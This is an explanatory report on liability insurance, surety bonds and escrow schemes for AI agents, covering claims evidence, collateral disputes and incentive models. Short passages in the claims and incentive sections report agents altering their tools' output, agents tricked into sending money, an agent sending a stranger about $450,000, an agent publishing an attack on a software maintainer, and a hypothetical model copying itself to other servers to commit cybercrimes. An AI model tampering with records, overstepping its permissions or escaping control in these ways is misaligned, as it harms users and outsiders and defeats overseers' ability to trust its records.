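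In June 2025 W&T settled with its two largest sureties, which had issued nearly 70% of its bonds by value, according to RTTNews' *W&T Settles With Surety Providers, Locks Premiums Through 2026*. Those sureties withdrew their collateral demands and agreed not to make new ones or raise premiums until the end of 2026. Two other sureties asked the court to make W&T post $105 million immediately. A magistrate judge found no evidence that W&T was in financial trouble, and in March 2026 the district judge refused the request, agreeing that the sureties' fears of imminent harm were "speculation".

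The rest of the case continues, and the court hasn't decided whether the sureties colluded. In August, W&T Offshore (2026) estimated that its claims against them could reach hundreds of millions of dollars, which antitrust law would triple if the company won.

The dispute is a warning for AI companies because the sureties demanded collateral after a change in regulation rather than a failure by W&T. If a government doubled the security it required from AI developers, their sureties might also ask for collateral on existing bonds. A developer that had spent its cash on computers could struggle to provide that collateral, even if its models were no more dangerous than before.

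Sureties also ask for collateral when a principal is financially weak. Hart Energy reported that Aspen American Insurance sued another offshore producer, Fieldwood Energy, in June for $19.2 million in collateral on bonds Aspen had issued about two years earlier. Aspen had demanded the money in the 60 days before the lawsuit. In May, the rating agency Fitch had downgraded Fieldwood to C, which signals a high risk of default.

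A surety has good reason to want collateral while the company still has assets, but demanding it can make bankruptcy more likely. Suppose the refund agent fails badly and half the vendor's customers leave. If the surety then demands $200,000 of the vendor's last $300,000, the vendor may be unable to pay its staff, and the surety could end up paying the claims it was worried about.

Courts don't always enforce a surety's demands for collateral quickly. In *Judge denies Crum & Forster's US Fire Insurance Company's $13.5M collateral demand*, Sellers describes a New York case in which three offshore operators had gone bankrupt and U.S. Fire had already received claims on their bonds. The judge still refused to make the companies that had signed the indemnity agreement post $13.5 million before trial, because U.S. Fire hadn't paid any of the claims or set money aside for them. U.S. Fire could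 still win at trial.

Other sureties have won court orders for collateral. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Company v. Pride Construction Inc*, the Fifth Circuit upheld a preliminary order requiring a contractor to post collateral under its indemnity agreement. Patti (2026), in *Oil Co. Can't Avoid Order To Post $28M Collateral, Judge Says*, reports that in November a Texas federal judge ordered an oil company and a related business to post nearly $28 million in collateral after rejecting their attempt to avoid a default judgment.

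An AI vendor should therefore negotiate the conditions for collateral before it signs. W&T's settlements are one model. According to W&T Offshore's quarterly report for June 2026, the two sureties can demand collateral before 2027 only in certain circumstances, including unpaid premiums, a third party's claim on a bond, insolvency proceedings, or a default that makes W&T's debt due early. These conditions protect a healthy company if its surety suddenly changes its mind. They would do little for the refund agent's vendor after a disastrous weekend, because the retailer's first claim on the bond would allow the surety to ask for cash.

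## Proving and paying claims against AI agents

When the retailer claims on the vendor's bond, the surety has to find out whether the vendor owes the money. An insurer would first check whether its own policy covers the loss. Both need reliable records of what the agent did.

### How an insurer handles a claim

Suppose the retailer has the liability policy described earlier, with a $2 million limit and a $50,000 deductible. On Monday it reports the 2,000 customers' demands to the insurer. A claims adjuster checks when the error happened, whether the policy covers this agent and the model behind it, and whether an exclusion applies. The adjuster then works out how much the retailer owes.

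If the customers sue, many liability policies require the insurer to defend the retailer by hiring and paying its lawyers. The insurer may do this while reserving the right to deny cover later. In some policies, legal costs count toward the limit, so a $300,000 defense would leave $1.7 million for the customers.

An insurer can also help stop the loss. Trout and colleagues note that cyber insurers run 24-hour hotlines and keep lawyers, investigators and publicists on call. They recommend that AI insurers add engineers who can isolate a faulty agent or return it to a safe version. If the 2,000 customers had arrived at a steady rate over three days, and the retailer had noticed the problem and switched off the agent after one day, the loss would have been about $333,000 instead of $1 million.

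Some claims will depend on which company's technology failed. For example, an insurance policy might exclude errors that originate in the underlying model. Trout and colleagues suggest checking for such errors by rerunning the customers' questions on the model without the vendor's software. If the model misreads the retailer's policy even when given the correct text, the model is probably at fault. Otherwise, the adjuster would examine the vendor's instructions and document search. Few claims will be large enough to justify this work.

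### How a surety handles a claim

In the bond example, the vendor has promised to repay the retailer within 30 days for refunds that the agent offers in violation of the written policy. The retailer honors the offers and sends an invoice for $1 million, but the vendor doesn't pay. The retailer then sends the surety the transcripts, the refund policy and proof of the refunds.

The surety also has to consider the vendor's defenses. The vendor might argue that the retailer had uploaded a draft policy with a 90-day return period, so the agent only repeated what the retailer gave it. A surety can generally rely on the principal's defenses, so it would owe nothing if this one succeeded.

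If the defense fails, the surety pays and demands repayment from the vendor. An insurer that settles a doubtful claim mostly bears the cost itself, but indemnity agreements often let a surety settle in good faith and still recover the money. The vendor may therefore have to repay the surety for a claim the vendor thinks it could have defeated.

### What evidence an AI claim needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the records that investigators need to explain an agent's failure. For the refund agent, the most useful would be:

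| Evidence | What it could show | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | The agent offered 90-day refunds | The vendor, the retailer and, for a limited time, the developer |
| Instructions to the agent | The vendor caused the error, or a customer tricked the agent | The vendor, and customers for their own messages |
| Model version and change log | An update came just before the error | The developer and the vendor |
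| Tool permissions and calls | The agent could issue refunds, and which ones it issued | The vendor, the retailer and the payment company |

The developer may delete its logs before anyone files a claim. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. The refund agent promised a 90-day return period, so a customer might first learn of the problem two months after the developer had deleted its copy of the logs.

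The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that this covers only logs they control. The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, and an ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk. The retailer should therefore set a log retention period in its contract with the vendor.

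Some evidence may never reach the vendor or the retailer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that deployers may not be able to monitor all the context users supply, and that evidence is harder to preserve when several agents work together. Evidence may also be lost if an agent followed an instruction on a web page that has since changed.

### Why a signed log isn't enough

It also matters who wrote the records. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's chat window recorded a confirmation for one email, but the separate server that issues approvals had no record of an approval for it. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the firm's claim. Proving the claim is harder, because the firm needs evidence that no email is missing from its records.

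A digital signature helps show that nobody has changed a log's entries, but it can't show that the log includes everything. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the logs an agent's software kept about itself. A tamper check flagged none of the 28, whereas a log kept outside the software revealed all of them.

The payment company has an independent record of every refund the agent paid. There is an independent record of what the agent promised only if the customer saved the conversation, and few will have. The vendor could solve much of this problem by automatically emailing each customer a transcript.

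If an essential record is missing, Zhao would call the claim undecidable rather than assume a violation. That makes sense for an auditor, but an insurance adjuster still has to pay or refuse the claim. Policies and bonds for AI agents should therefore state which party loses the dispute if the vendor can't produce its logs.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

Two proposals from 2026 would settle many claims by rules the parties agree on before the agent starts work. In April, *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Agentic Risk Standard, an open-source set of rules for paying AI agents and compensating their users.

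If an agent only produces something, such as a report, a third party holds the user's fee in escrow until someone has checked the work. The fee goes to the provider if the work passes and back to the user if it fails. If the agent also handles the user's money, an underwriter can cover that money for a premium and may require the provider to post collateral.

Every job goes through five phases:

1. **Request:** the user describes the job.
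2. **Negotiation:** the two sides agree on terms and sign them.
3. **Transaction:** the user puts the fee in escrow, and the agent does the work.
4. **Evaluation:** an evaluator checks the result against the agreement.
5. **Closed:** the system has settled the fee, the collateral and any claim.

The parties can also cancel a job along the way. If the agent handles the user's money and the user buys cover, the job normally passes through seven further states in the transaction phase. In the paper's example, a user wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars and agrees to a $2 fee:

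| State | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Awaiting underwriting request | The provider asks for cover |
| Underwriter's review | The underwriter approves, asking for a $0.20 premium and $1 of collateral |
| Premium pending | The user pays $0.20 |
| Collateral requested | The provider locks up $1 |
| Approval pending | The user approves the release of the $10 |
| Releasable | The system releases the $10 |
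| Execution pending | The agent exchanges the money and submits a bank receipt |

Two other states deal with jobs that don't get cover. If the underwriter rejects the job, the user declines the premium, or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can move to "override pending". The user then either accepts the full risk and goes ahead without cover, or stops the job, which moves it to "cancelled".

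If the agent loses the whole $10 and the policy covers the loss, the user recovers $1 from the provider's collateral and $9 from the underwriter. The user also gets the $2 fee back, and so loses only the $0.20 premium. Fortune (2026) illustrates the standard with a $10,000 exchange in which the agent makes an unauthorized leveraged bet. At the same rates, the underwriter would collect a $200 premium for each job and pay $9,000 for each failure, so it would lose money if more than about one such job in 45 failed.

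The standard works best for single jobs with a clear sum at stake. It would be awkward for the refund agent, whose promises cost $1 million even though no one handed it any money. It also relies on the evaluator to decide whether the agent failed, which may be the hardest part of a dispute.

### What happened in the simulation

Wenyue Hua and colleagues tested the standard on 5,000 simulated jobs that put users' money at risk. The median job involved about $55, and the average chance of failure was 15%. Users bought cover if they thought their expected loss was greater than the premium. Providers became less willing to post collateral as the amount rose. When a provider refused, the user went ahead unprotected half the time.

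The underwriter based its premium on the part of the loss that the collateral wouldn't cover. For example, if a $100 job had a 15% chance of failure and the provider posted $25 in collateral, the underwriter would risk $75. Its expected payout would be 15% of $75, or $11.25, and adding a 60% margin would bring the premium to $18.

In the main test, the underwriter knew each job's true chance of failure. When it charged no margin, users chose cover for 44.6% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended insolvent, with a balance of −$1,412. A 10% margin left it with $3,419, and a 60% margin left it with $9,431, its best result. At a 100% margin, the highest tested, users chose cover for only 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

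The paper correctly concludes that underwriters need a margin to survive, but the $1,412 loss is weak evidence for this. With no margin, the premium equals the average payout, so the underwriter should break even on average, and different random numbers might have produced a profit. The underwriter needs a margin because a run of bad luck can otherwise bankrupt it.

The 61% also overstates the benefit to users because it leaves out the premiums they paid. With no margin, users as a group pay the underwriter about as much as they get back. They gain protection against large losses, but their average savings come mainly from the providers' collateral.

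Misjudging the risk did far more damage than charging no margin. When the underwriter recognized none of the risk, its formula set the premium at zero. Users chose cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost $67,483. Wenyue Hua and colleagues didn't try to match real failure rates, so actual underwriters can't use these results to set premiums.

### Verifiable Agent Insurance

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, October 2026) proposes paying users automatically when an agent breaks a promise that software can check. For example, the provider of an email assistant might promise that the assistant will write only to people on an approved list.

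The provider registers the promise on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed so that no single party can rewrite it. It also sets a fixed payout and deposits a reserve. While the agent works, recording software logs each tool use and any permission the user gave. The provider keeps the log, but after each entry the software sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the log so far.

A user who spots a violation files a challenge and posts a bond, which here means a small deposit to discourage baseless claims. The provider has three days to send its log to an independent verifier. The verifier compares the log with the fingerprints and checks whether the agent broke the promise.

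In the paper's example, the reserve is 1 ETH and the payout is 0.1 ETH. (ETH is the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 0.1 ETH is worth a few hundred dollars.) Suppose the assistant emails a stranger and the user posts a bond of 0.01 ETH. The system sets aside 0.1 ETH from the reserve. If the verifier confirms the violation, the user receives 0.11 ETH, including the returned bond. If there was no violation, the 0.1 ETH goes back to the reserve and the provider keeps the bond. If the provider sends no log, or one that doesn't match the fingerprints, the user wins the claim.

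The payout stays at 0.1 ETH even if the email cost the user $50,000. After ten payouts the reserve is empty, and the next claimant has to wait until someone adds money.

The user's fingerprint can expose a deleted record. In one test, the provider deleted an unauthorized action from its log before committing the log to the blockchain. The verifier ruled for the user if the user supplied a fingerprint, and otherwise found no violation. Agents may also tamper with records. Cheng Hua and colleagues cite METR's finding that OpenAI agents involved in a hacking incident had altered their tools' output in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

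### How often it detected violations

Cheng Hua and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks. It detected at least one violation in 451 of the 709 runs that contained one, or 63.6%. This rose to 79.8% when they changed the agents' software to record more information, such as a user's approval, in a structured form. The false-positive rate was 6.7% before the change and 7.4% after it.

The combined figures overstate how well the system would catch the refund agent's violations. Most of the violations came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers trick agents into actions such as sending them money. The system caught 93% of those violations, but only 18% of the ones on a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, or 60% with structured records.

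The system would probably have missed the refund error, because it checks only what tools and permissions record, and the agent made its false offers in ordinary conversation. The vendor could require the agent to use a special tool for every offer, but the agent might still mention a refund without using the tool.

False positives could also be expensive. Suppose 1% of 10,000 sessions contain a violation. At the original rates, the system would find about 64 of the 100 real violations and flag about 663 of the 9,900 clean sessions. If users challenged every flagged session, more than 90% of the payouts would go to people whose agents had done nothing wrong.

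The real share could be much lower, because most users wouldn't challenge a session that went well, though some might do so to collect the payout. In most of the false positives, the user had authorized the agent's action, but only in ordinary language. For example, one user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed her address, which wasn't on the approved list.

### Whose money pays

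Verifiable Agent Insurance is closer to a bond than to insurance, because the provider backs its promise with its own deposit and no insurer takes over the loss. It isn't a full surety bond, though, because no outside guarantor checks the provider's finances or pays when the reserve runs out.

The Agentic Risk Standard includes real insurance when the user buys cover, because an underwriter then accepts the risk for a premium. The provider's collateral works like a deductible. If an agent charging a $20 fee lost a user $10,000, escrow alone would return only the $20.

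*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes Recourse, a related system that can come closer to a surety bond because it lets either the agent's operator or an outside surety post the deposit. For example, if an agent deletes too much of a database, Recourse first tries to restore a backup and then pays for any remaining loss. It can pay automatically when the cloud provider has signed the evidence or when anyone can check the evidence independently. Claims with weaker evidence go to arbitration.

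| Scheme | Whose money pays | Who bears the loss beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | The insurer's, above the deductible | The policyholder |
| Surety bond | The surety's, which the principal must repay | The principal, or the obligee if the principal can't pay |
| Agentic Risk Standard, with cover | The provider's collateral, then the underwriter's | The user |
| Verifiable Agent Insurance | The provider's reserve | The user, unless someone adds to the reserve |
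| Recourse | The operator's or surety's deposit | The affected customer |

In tests on a simulated database, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% compared with permission checks and repairs alone. An ordinary escrow account with the same payout rules did equally well, so the benefit came from the deposit and the rules. The blockchain mainly prevents one company from controlling the money.

### Disputed intent, provoked violations and outsiders

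Automatic claim payment works best when nobody has to decide what the user meant. Cheng Hua and colleagues describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent cryptocurrency worth about $450,000, by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. If there had been a promise to cap each payment, this transfer could have been identified as a violation without anyone asking about intent.

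Suppose a user asks an agent to get the best exchange rate today, and the agent waits all afternoon while the rate gets worse. The records would show what the user asked for, but not how much risk the user wanted to take. The Agentic Risk Standard would leave that judgment to the evaluator, and Verifiable Agent Insurance excludes promises that need such judgments. Even a complete record of an approval can't show what the person understood when giving it.

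Verifiable Agent Insurance also pays users who deliberately trick an agent into breaking a promise, on the grounds that an agent should resist such tricks. Insurers, by contrast, can usually refuse to pay for a loss the claimant staged. Paying these users rewards people for finding weaknesses, but a user who finds a reliable one could empty the 1 ETH reserve in ten sessions. A provider could do the same in its own sessions, moving the reserve back to itself before customers file their claims. According to the paper, the provider would lose its reputation by doing this, but that wouldn't deter a provider that was about to close anyway.

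People outside the session can't claim. If the retailer is the registered user, neither its 2,000 customers nor the rival whose heaters the agent called dangerous would receive anything. In one reported case, an agent published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The maintainer wasn't the agent's user, and the system can't determine whether an article is defamatory. Liability insurance is much better suited to these victims, because it can pay for harm to people who never dealt with the policyholder.

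### The cost of idle deposits

A deposit protects users even if the provider goes bankrupt, as long as the provider's other creditors can't reach the money. But the provider can't use that money for anything else. If its capital costs 10% a year, a $1 million deposit costs it $100,000 a year, compared with $10,000 for a bond at 1%. Separate $1 million deposits for 20 retailers would tie up $20 million. A single $1 million deposit shared by all of them would be much cheaper, but one faulty update could use it up in a weekend.

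Recourse requires the deposit to cover all open claims plus the largest possible payout on the next action. Verifiable Agent Insurance instead lets the provider choose the size of its reserve. A user can check that reserve before starting a session, but the money may be gone by the time the user files a claim.

A vendor with $300,000 in working capital could set aside enough money to cover small promises, such as paying $50 whenever its agent sends a refund to the wrong account, but not the $1 million promise the retailer wanted.

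## How insurance and bonds change the incentive to prevent harm

A company that can't pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million whose nuclear plant could cause $1 billion of harm. The same amounts could apply to an AI company, and we can compare insurance with a bond by adding a few hypothetical figures.

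Suppose a company's AI system has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. If the company spends $8 million a year on precautions, such as testing every new version, the chance falls to 1%. Expected harm then falls from $20 million to $10 million a year, so the precautions save society an expected $10 million a year and cost the company $8 million.

The company looks only at its own saving:

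Company's saving = fall in the chance of an accident × the most it can lose

An uninsured company can lose only its $200 million, so the precautions reduce its expected loss by 1% of that, or $2 million. Because they cost $8 million, the company doesn't take them. They would pay for themselves only if it had at least $800 million to lose.

The company is also too willing to deploy the system. Without precautions, it expects accidents to cost it $4 million a year, so it will deploy for any annual profit above that, even though the expected harm is $20 million a year.

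These figures assume strict liability, under which the company owes damages no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a careful company owes nothing, so the precautions would save it the whole $4 million instead of half. That still isn't enough to make them worthwhile for this company, but they would be worthwhile for a company with $400 million, half the amount needed under strict liability. Shavell finds the same pattern in his general model. The negligence rule has this advantage only if courts know which precautions a careful AI company should take, and they may not.

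The owners may also have more to lose than the company's current assets. Trout describes work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that bankruptcy also costs the owners their future profits. If those profits were worth $700 million, the precautions would save the owners $9 million, so the owners would pay for them. A start-up that is running out of money has less reason to pay, because spending $8 million on safety might bankrupt it.

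### A $1 billion policy

Now suppose the company has a policy that covers the whole $1 billion. Excluding the insurer's expenses, a fair premium is $20 million without precautions and $10 million with them.

If the insurer can't tell whether the company takes precautions, it charges $20 million either way. The company then saves nothing by being careful, so its incentive falls from $2 million to zero. Victims still benefit, because they can collect $1 billion instead of $200 million, but the policy doesn't make the accident less likely. Shavell warns that the utility in his example might cut back on safety inspections or staff training for this reason. He adds that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because of the same worry.

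If the premium tracks the risk, the precautions save the company $10 million. It takes them and ends up $2 million better off.

This works only if the insurer cuts the $20 million premium by at least $8 million, or 40%, for a company that takes the precautions. Trout and colleagues put cyber insurers' discounts at up to 25%, which would be worth only $5 million here. A company offered half the discount its precautions justified would be as careless as one offered no discount.

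A deductible, the usual remedy for moral hazard, can't solve the problem. Even if the company had to pay the first $200 million of any loss, its incentive to prevent harm under a flat premium would be $2 million, the same as without insurance.

Small policies also add little to the incentive to take precautions. With a limit of $50 million, Munich Re's maximum, precautions would cut a premium that tracked the risk from $1 million to $500,000. Including the company's own $2 million saving, they would save it $2.5 million. The company would need about $600 million of cover for the precautions to pay for themselves.

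The company also has little reason to buy the full policy. It expects to pay $4 million a year if it is uninsured and careless, but would pay $18 million if it were insured and careful. Shavell shows that a company that cares only about its average result will never buy liability cover if its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, because part of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A company that dislikes risk may buy cover, but only if it has enough assets to protect. The companies whose incentives most need correcting are therefore the least likely to buy insurance unless required to.

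### A $1 billion bond

The company could instead obtain a bond that guarantees it will pay up to $1 billion in damages. If the accident happens and the victims win their claims, the surety pays them, recovers the company's $200 million and loses the other $800 million. The surety's expected loss is 2% of $800 million, or $16 million a year, and the precautions reduce this to $8 million.

If the surety's fee reflects the difference, the company saves $8 million on the fee and $2 million on its own expected loss, for a total of $10 million, the same as with the risk-based insurance premium. If the fee is flat, the company still saves the $2 million, because the indemnity agreement makes it repay the surety as much as it can. A badly priced bond therefore preserves a weak incentive to prevent harm, while a badly priced insurance policy removes it.

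A surety probably wouldn't accept an expected loss of $16 million, or even $8 million. It would be more likely to demand $800 million in collateral, which the company doesn't have, so the company couldn't deploy its system. That would prevent the harm, but society would also lose the benefits, even if they were worth far more than the $18 million a year in precautions and remaining expected harm.

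Demanding full collateral has much the same effect as a law allowing only companies with $1 billion to deploy such systems. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares such laws with compulsory insurance. In his model, the best asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. People whose assets fall just short of the harm already have nearly the right incentives, so excluding them prevents useful activity and makes almost no difference to safety.

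If insurers can observe how careful their customers are, the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement. If they can't, either requirement can be better. In one of Shavell's examples, people with assets of 20 or 50 might cause harm of 100, and a precaution costing 2.49 cuts the chance from 15% to 10%. The precaution saves the richer people 2.50 on average, so they take it, but it saves the poorer people only 1, so they don't. A rule requiring assets of 50 keeps out only the poorer group. An insurance requirement strict enough to do the same would force the richer people to buy cover too. After paying the premium, they would have less than 50 to lose, so the precaution would no longer be worthwhile for them.

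This example works only because 2.50 is barely more than 2.49, so it shows that asset requirements can work better, not that they usually do. The effect is small for the AI company. If it paid $10 million from its assets for a $500 million policy with a flat premium, it would have $190 million left to lose, and its incentive to prevent harm would fall from $2 million to $1.9 million.

In Shavell's model, people can make an accident less likely but not less severe. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, study people who can make an accident less severe but not less likely, and find that it can be best to ban those who are judgment-proof from the activity. AI companies can do both, since testing may prevent a failure and a quick way to switch off the system may limit the damage. The theory therefore doesn't establish that a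 surety's demand for full collateral is too strict, although it gives good reason to suspect so.

### The same company with $5 billion

A company with $5 billion can pay for the whole accident, so even without insurance it has the full incentive to take the precautions, which save it an expected $10 million. A surety could expect the company to repay it in full, so it would lose almost nothing whether or not the company was careful. An insurer would still have to pay $1 billion after an accident, and the precautions would still cut its expected claims from $20 million to $10 million.

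| Arrangement | Precautions save the $200 million company | Precautions save the $5 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance or bond | $2 million | $10 million |
| Full policy, flat premium | Nothing | Nothing |
| Full policy, premium tracks risk | $10 million | $10 million |
| Full bond, flat fee | $2 million | $10 million |
| Full bond, fee tracks the surety's risk | $10 million | $10 million |
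| Full bond, $800 million in collateral | It can't deploy | $10 million |

The precautions cost $8 million, so the company takes them only where the table shows $10 million. A flat premium weakens the incentive most for the richer company, which would have taken the precautions without insurance. A bond doesn't change that company's incentive, but the surety adds no useful pressure.

### Loss pricing and loss avoidance

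An insurer cares about the claims it expects to pay, whereas a surety cares about those it expects to pay and can't recover from the bonded company. For a surety, avoiding losses may therefore be very different from avoiding harm to the public.

*The Importance of Surety Bonds in Construction* describes surety as "designed to prevent loss". That is reasonable for a building project, because a contractor's failure harms the owner and costs the surety money at the same time. An AI accident harms the public first, and the surety loses money only if the company can't pay for the harm.

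Suppose two companies apply for the $1 billion bond. One has $200 million and takes the precautions, so the surety's expected loss is 1% of $800 million, or $8 million. The other has $900 million and takes none, so the expected loss is 2% of $100 million, or $2 million. The surety would prefer the careless company, although it is twice as likely to cause the accident. An insurer pricing the risk correctly would charge the careless company $20 million and the careful one $10 million.

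The surety can also protect itself without directly making anyone safer, for example by asking a parent company worth $5 billion to sign the indemnity agreement. The parent would then have the full $1 billion at stake, so it has good reason to insist on the precautions if it controls its subsidiary. Shavell makes a similar argument for holding parent companies liable. The argument is much weaker for a passive investor who signs the agreement but has no say over testing.

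A bond could do more for safety if it guaranteed that the company would take the precautions, rather than that it would pay damages. If the company had to forfeit $10 million for each year it skipped them, complying would save it $10 million, and it would need only $10 million in assets for the full amount to influence its decision. As with the refund vendor's safeguards, this would depend on reliable evidence of compliance and an enforceable sum.

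In practice, the two businesses overlap. Insurers turn away bad applicants, which can stop a company from deploying its system if it needs cover to do so. According to the construction brochure, sureties also vary their fees with the contractor and with the size, type and length of the project, and most sureties are subsidiaries or divisions of insurance companies. Still, an insurer can accept a company that will probably cause claims if the premium is high enough, while a surety can accept a dangerous company that is rich enough.

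### The case for insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers, besides charging careless clients more, often regulate safety and sometimes do it better than governments.

One argument is that competition between insurers can lead an AI company to take precautions without an insurer forcing it to. Suppose one insurer charges the company $20 million for cover, and another charges $10 million on condition that the company spends $8 million on precautions. The second offer costs $18 million in total, so a company that has to insure should choose it.

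The insurer also gains from precautions after it has sold the policy. If it has already collected $20 million, it could pay for the $8 million of testing itself and still gain $2 million, because its expected claims would fall by $10 million.

In a condensed version of the article, published by the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue compare risk-based premiums to a tax on the harm a company is likely to cause. Unlike a uniform safety rule, such a premium lets each company decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose the same precautions would cost a second AI company $12 million. A $10 million discount would persuade only the first company to take them. A rule requiring them would waste $2 million at the second.

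Insurers can also teach customers about risks they don't understand. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to inspect landfills, and product liability insurers review designs and warnings. An insurer covering AI risks could advise a small vendor that has never investigated a serious failure. After an accident, claims adjusters turn vague legal duties into simple rules that customers can follow. If a vendor knows its insurer always asks for logs, it knows to keep them, which is clearer than being told to take "reasonable care".

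Ben-Shahar and Logue also defend letting an insurer wait for a claim, instead of checking every application thoroughly, and cancel the policy if the customer lied about something important. This saves the insurer money and encourages honesty. But it fits less well with protecting the public, because if the insurer cancels the AI company's policy after the accident, the victims are back to sharing $200 million.

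Ben-Shahar and Logue's strongest example involving judgment-proof companies is pollution. Many polluters couldn't pay for a major cleanup, and some damage appears only years later, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter them. They report that specialized insurers inspect these companies and offer discounts of up to 30% for joining stricter environmental programs. A 30% discount would save the AI company $6 million, a much stronger incentive than $2 million but still less than its precautions would cost.

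They accept that some insurance creates moral hazard and that insurers' interests can differ from society's. Their evidence includes a drop in fuel tank accidents after owners moved to private insurance. It shows that insurers can improve safety in some industries, but not that they will do so for AI.

### Objections to the regulation thesis

The law professors Daniel Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham call the idea that insurers reduce harm the "regulation thesis" and consider it too optimistic. They object mainly that most of what insurers do only limits the carelessness that insurance encourages. If a flat-premium policy cuts the AI company's incentive from $2 million to zero and a deductible brings it back to $2 million, the insurer has prevented no more harm than the threat of a lawsuit would have prevented without insurance.

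This standard is fair, and it rules out a lot of evidence that sounds impressive. An insurer may require audits, training and deductibles without making its customers safer than they would be uninsured.

Critics also object that insurers fail to work together, which matters when safety measures last longer than a policy. If an insurer pays for research that makes an AI company safer for five years, but the company switches to a rival insurer after one, the rival gets most of the benefit. The first insurer might therefore decline to pay for research that would be well worth the money for insurers as a group.

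Schwarcz has since applied these doubts to AI. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' risk. The insurers mostly set premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so customers gained little by improving their security. This pricing corresponds to the flat premium, the worst for safety of the arrangements in the worked example.

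Better pricing might not be enough to prevent harm. Cyber insurers often didn't know which safeguards worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar trouble with AI agents, but accept that insurers may be able to model the risks of driverless cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to count.

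They also warn that insurers may reduce liability instead of risk. Suppose an insurer could spend $1 million on lawyers who would keep enough evidence out of court to halve the damages that victims can win. Its expected claims would fall from $20 million to $10 million. Testing would reduce them by the same amount but cost $8 million, so the insurer would prefer the lawyers, even though the chance of an accident would stay at 2%. An insurer's expected claims can therefore be as misleading a measure of public harm as a surety's unrecovered losses.

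*The Dark Side of Insurance* raises the broader concern that insurers as a group need risk to stay in business, even though a single insurer benefits in the short term when its customers become safer. If an insurer keeps 30% of each premium for expenses and profit, the AI company's premium is about $28.6 million without precautions and $14.3 million with them. The insurer's share falls from $8.6 million to $4.3 million once the lower premium takes effect. This would be a serious problem if insurers could agree to keep AI dangerous, but competition makes such an agreement difficult. Safer systems could also increase insurance sales, since many insurers currently avoid AI risks and many customers might find cover too expensive.

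### Trout's test

Trout tries to settle the dispute by asking whether an insurer's efforts to prevent harm outweigh the moral hazard created by its policy. Insurance has a "net regulatory effect" if they do and a net hazard effect if they don't. Trout works at AIUC, which would benefit from greater demand for AI insurance, although he says the company didn't fund the paper.

In the worked example, whether insurance strengthens a company's incentive to take precautions depends on how much money the company has. Under a full policy, the discount for precautions is the company's only financial reason to take them. Any discount above $2 million gives the company with $200 million a stronger incentive than it had without insurance, but the company with $5 billion needs the full $10 million discount to have the same incentive as before.

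Insurance can improve safety only if something is already distorting a company's decisions. Trout finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning that they have too few assets to pay the damages they would owe. This depends on the size of the accident, though, and some harms could exceed what any company can pay. He expects other distortions to matter more, including overconfidence, competition and the hope of a government bailout.

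Suppose the managers of the $5 billion company wrongly believe that the yearly chance of an accident is 0.4%, and that precautions would halve it. They think the precautions are worth $2 million and refuse to spend $8 million on them. An insurer that knew the true chances would offer a $10 million discount for taking the precautions. The managers would have to take that discount seriously even if they thought the insurer was wrong. But they would also think the insurance was far too expensive, so they probably wouldn't buy it voluntarily.

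A premium can also make a rare accident matter to managers who expect to leave soon. A manager who stays three years has a 94% chance of seeing no accident even without precautions, but has to explain the premium every year.

Competing AI companies may not fund safety research that would benefit them all. Suppose $30 million of research would halve the risk at five companies, saving each at most $10 million. No company would pay for the research alone, but an insurer covering all five would save up to $50 million. This is one of the better arguments for specialized AI insurers, as long as the companies can't immediately take their reduced risk to another insurer.

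Trout expects insurers to contribute less to preventing harm when the victims are a company's own customers, because customers can switch to a safer product. The vendor of the refund agent will probably lose business after a disastrous weekend whether or not it has insurance. Insurers can do more when the victims are outsiders. In one of Trout's examples, a model that is still being tested copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. The victims weren't the developer's customers, so they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

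Shavell similarly concludes in his 2005 paper that requirements to hold assets or insurance tend to be undesirable when a company harms only its customers. Both arguments assume that customers know roughly how dangerous the product is, which is doubtful when the customer is a retailer that can't examine the model behind its AI agent.

Trout also argues that insurers are better than young AI companies at thinking about rare disasters. European rules, for example, require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year of foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. That should make them take unlikely events seriously, but it doesn't give them the data to estimate how likely a new model is to fail. Insurers can still require safeguards when they can't price the risk accurately, but that helps only if they know which safeguards work.

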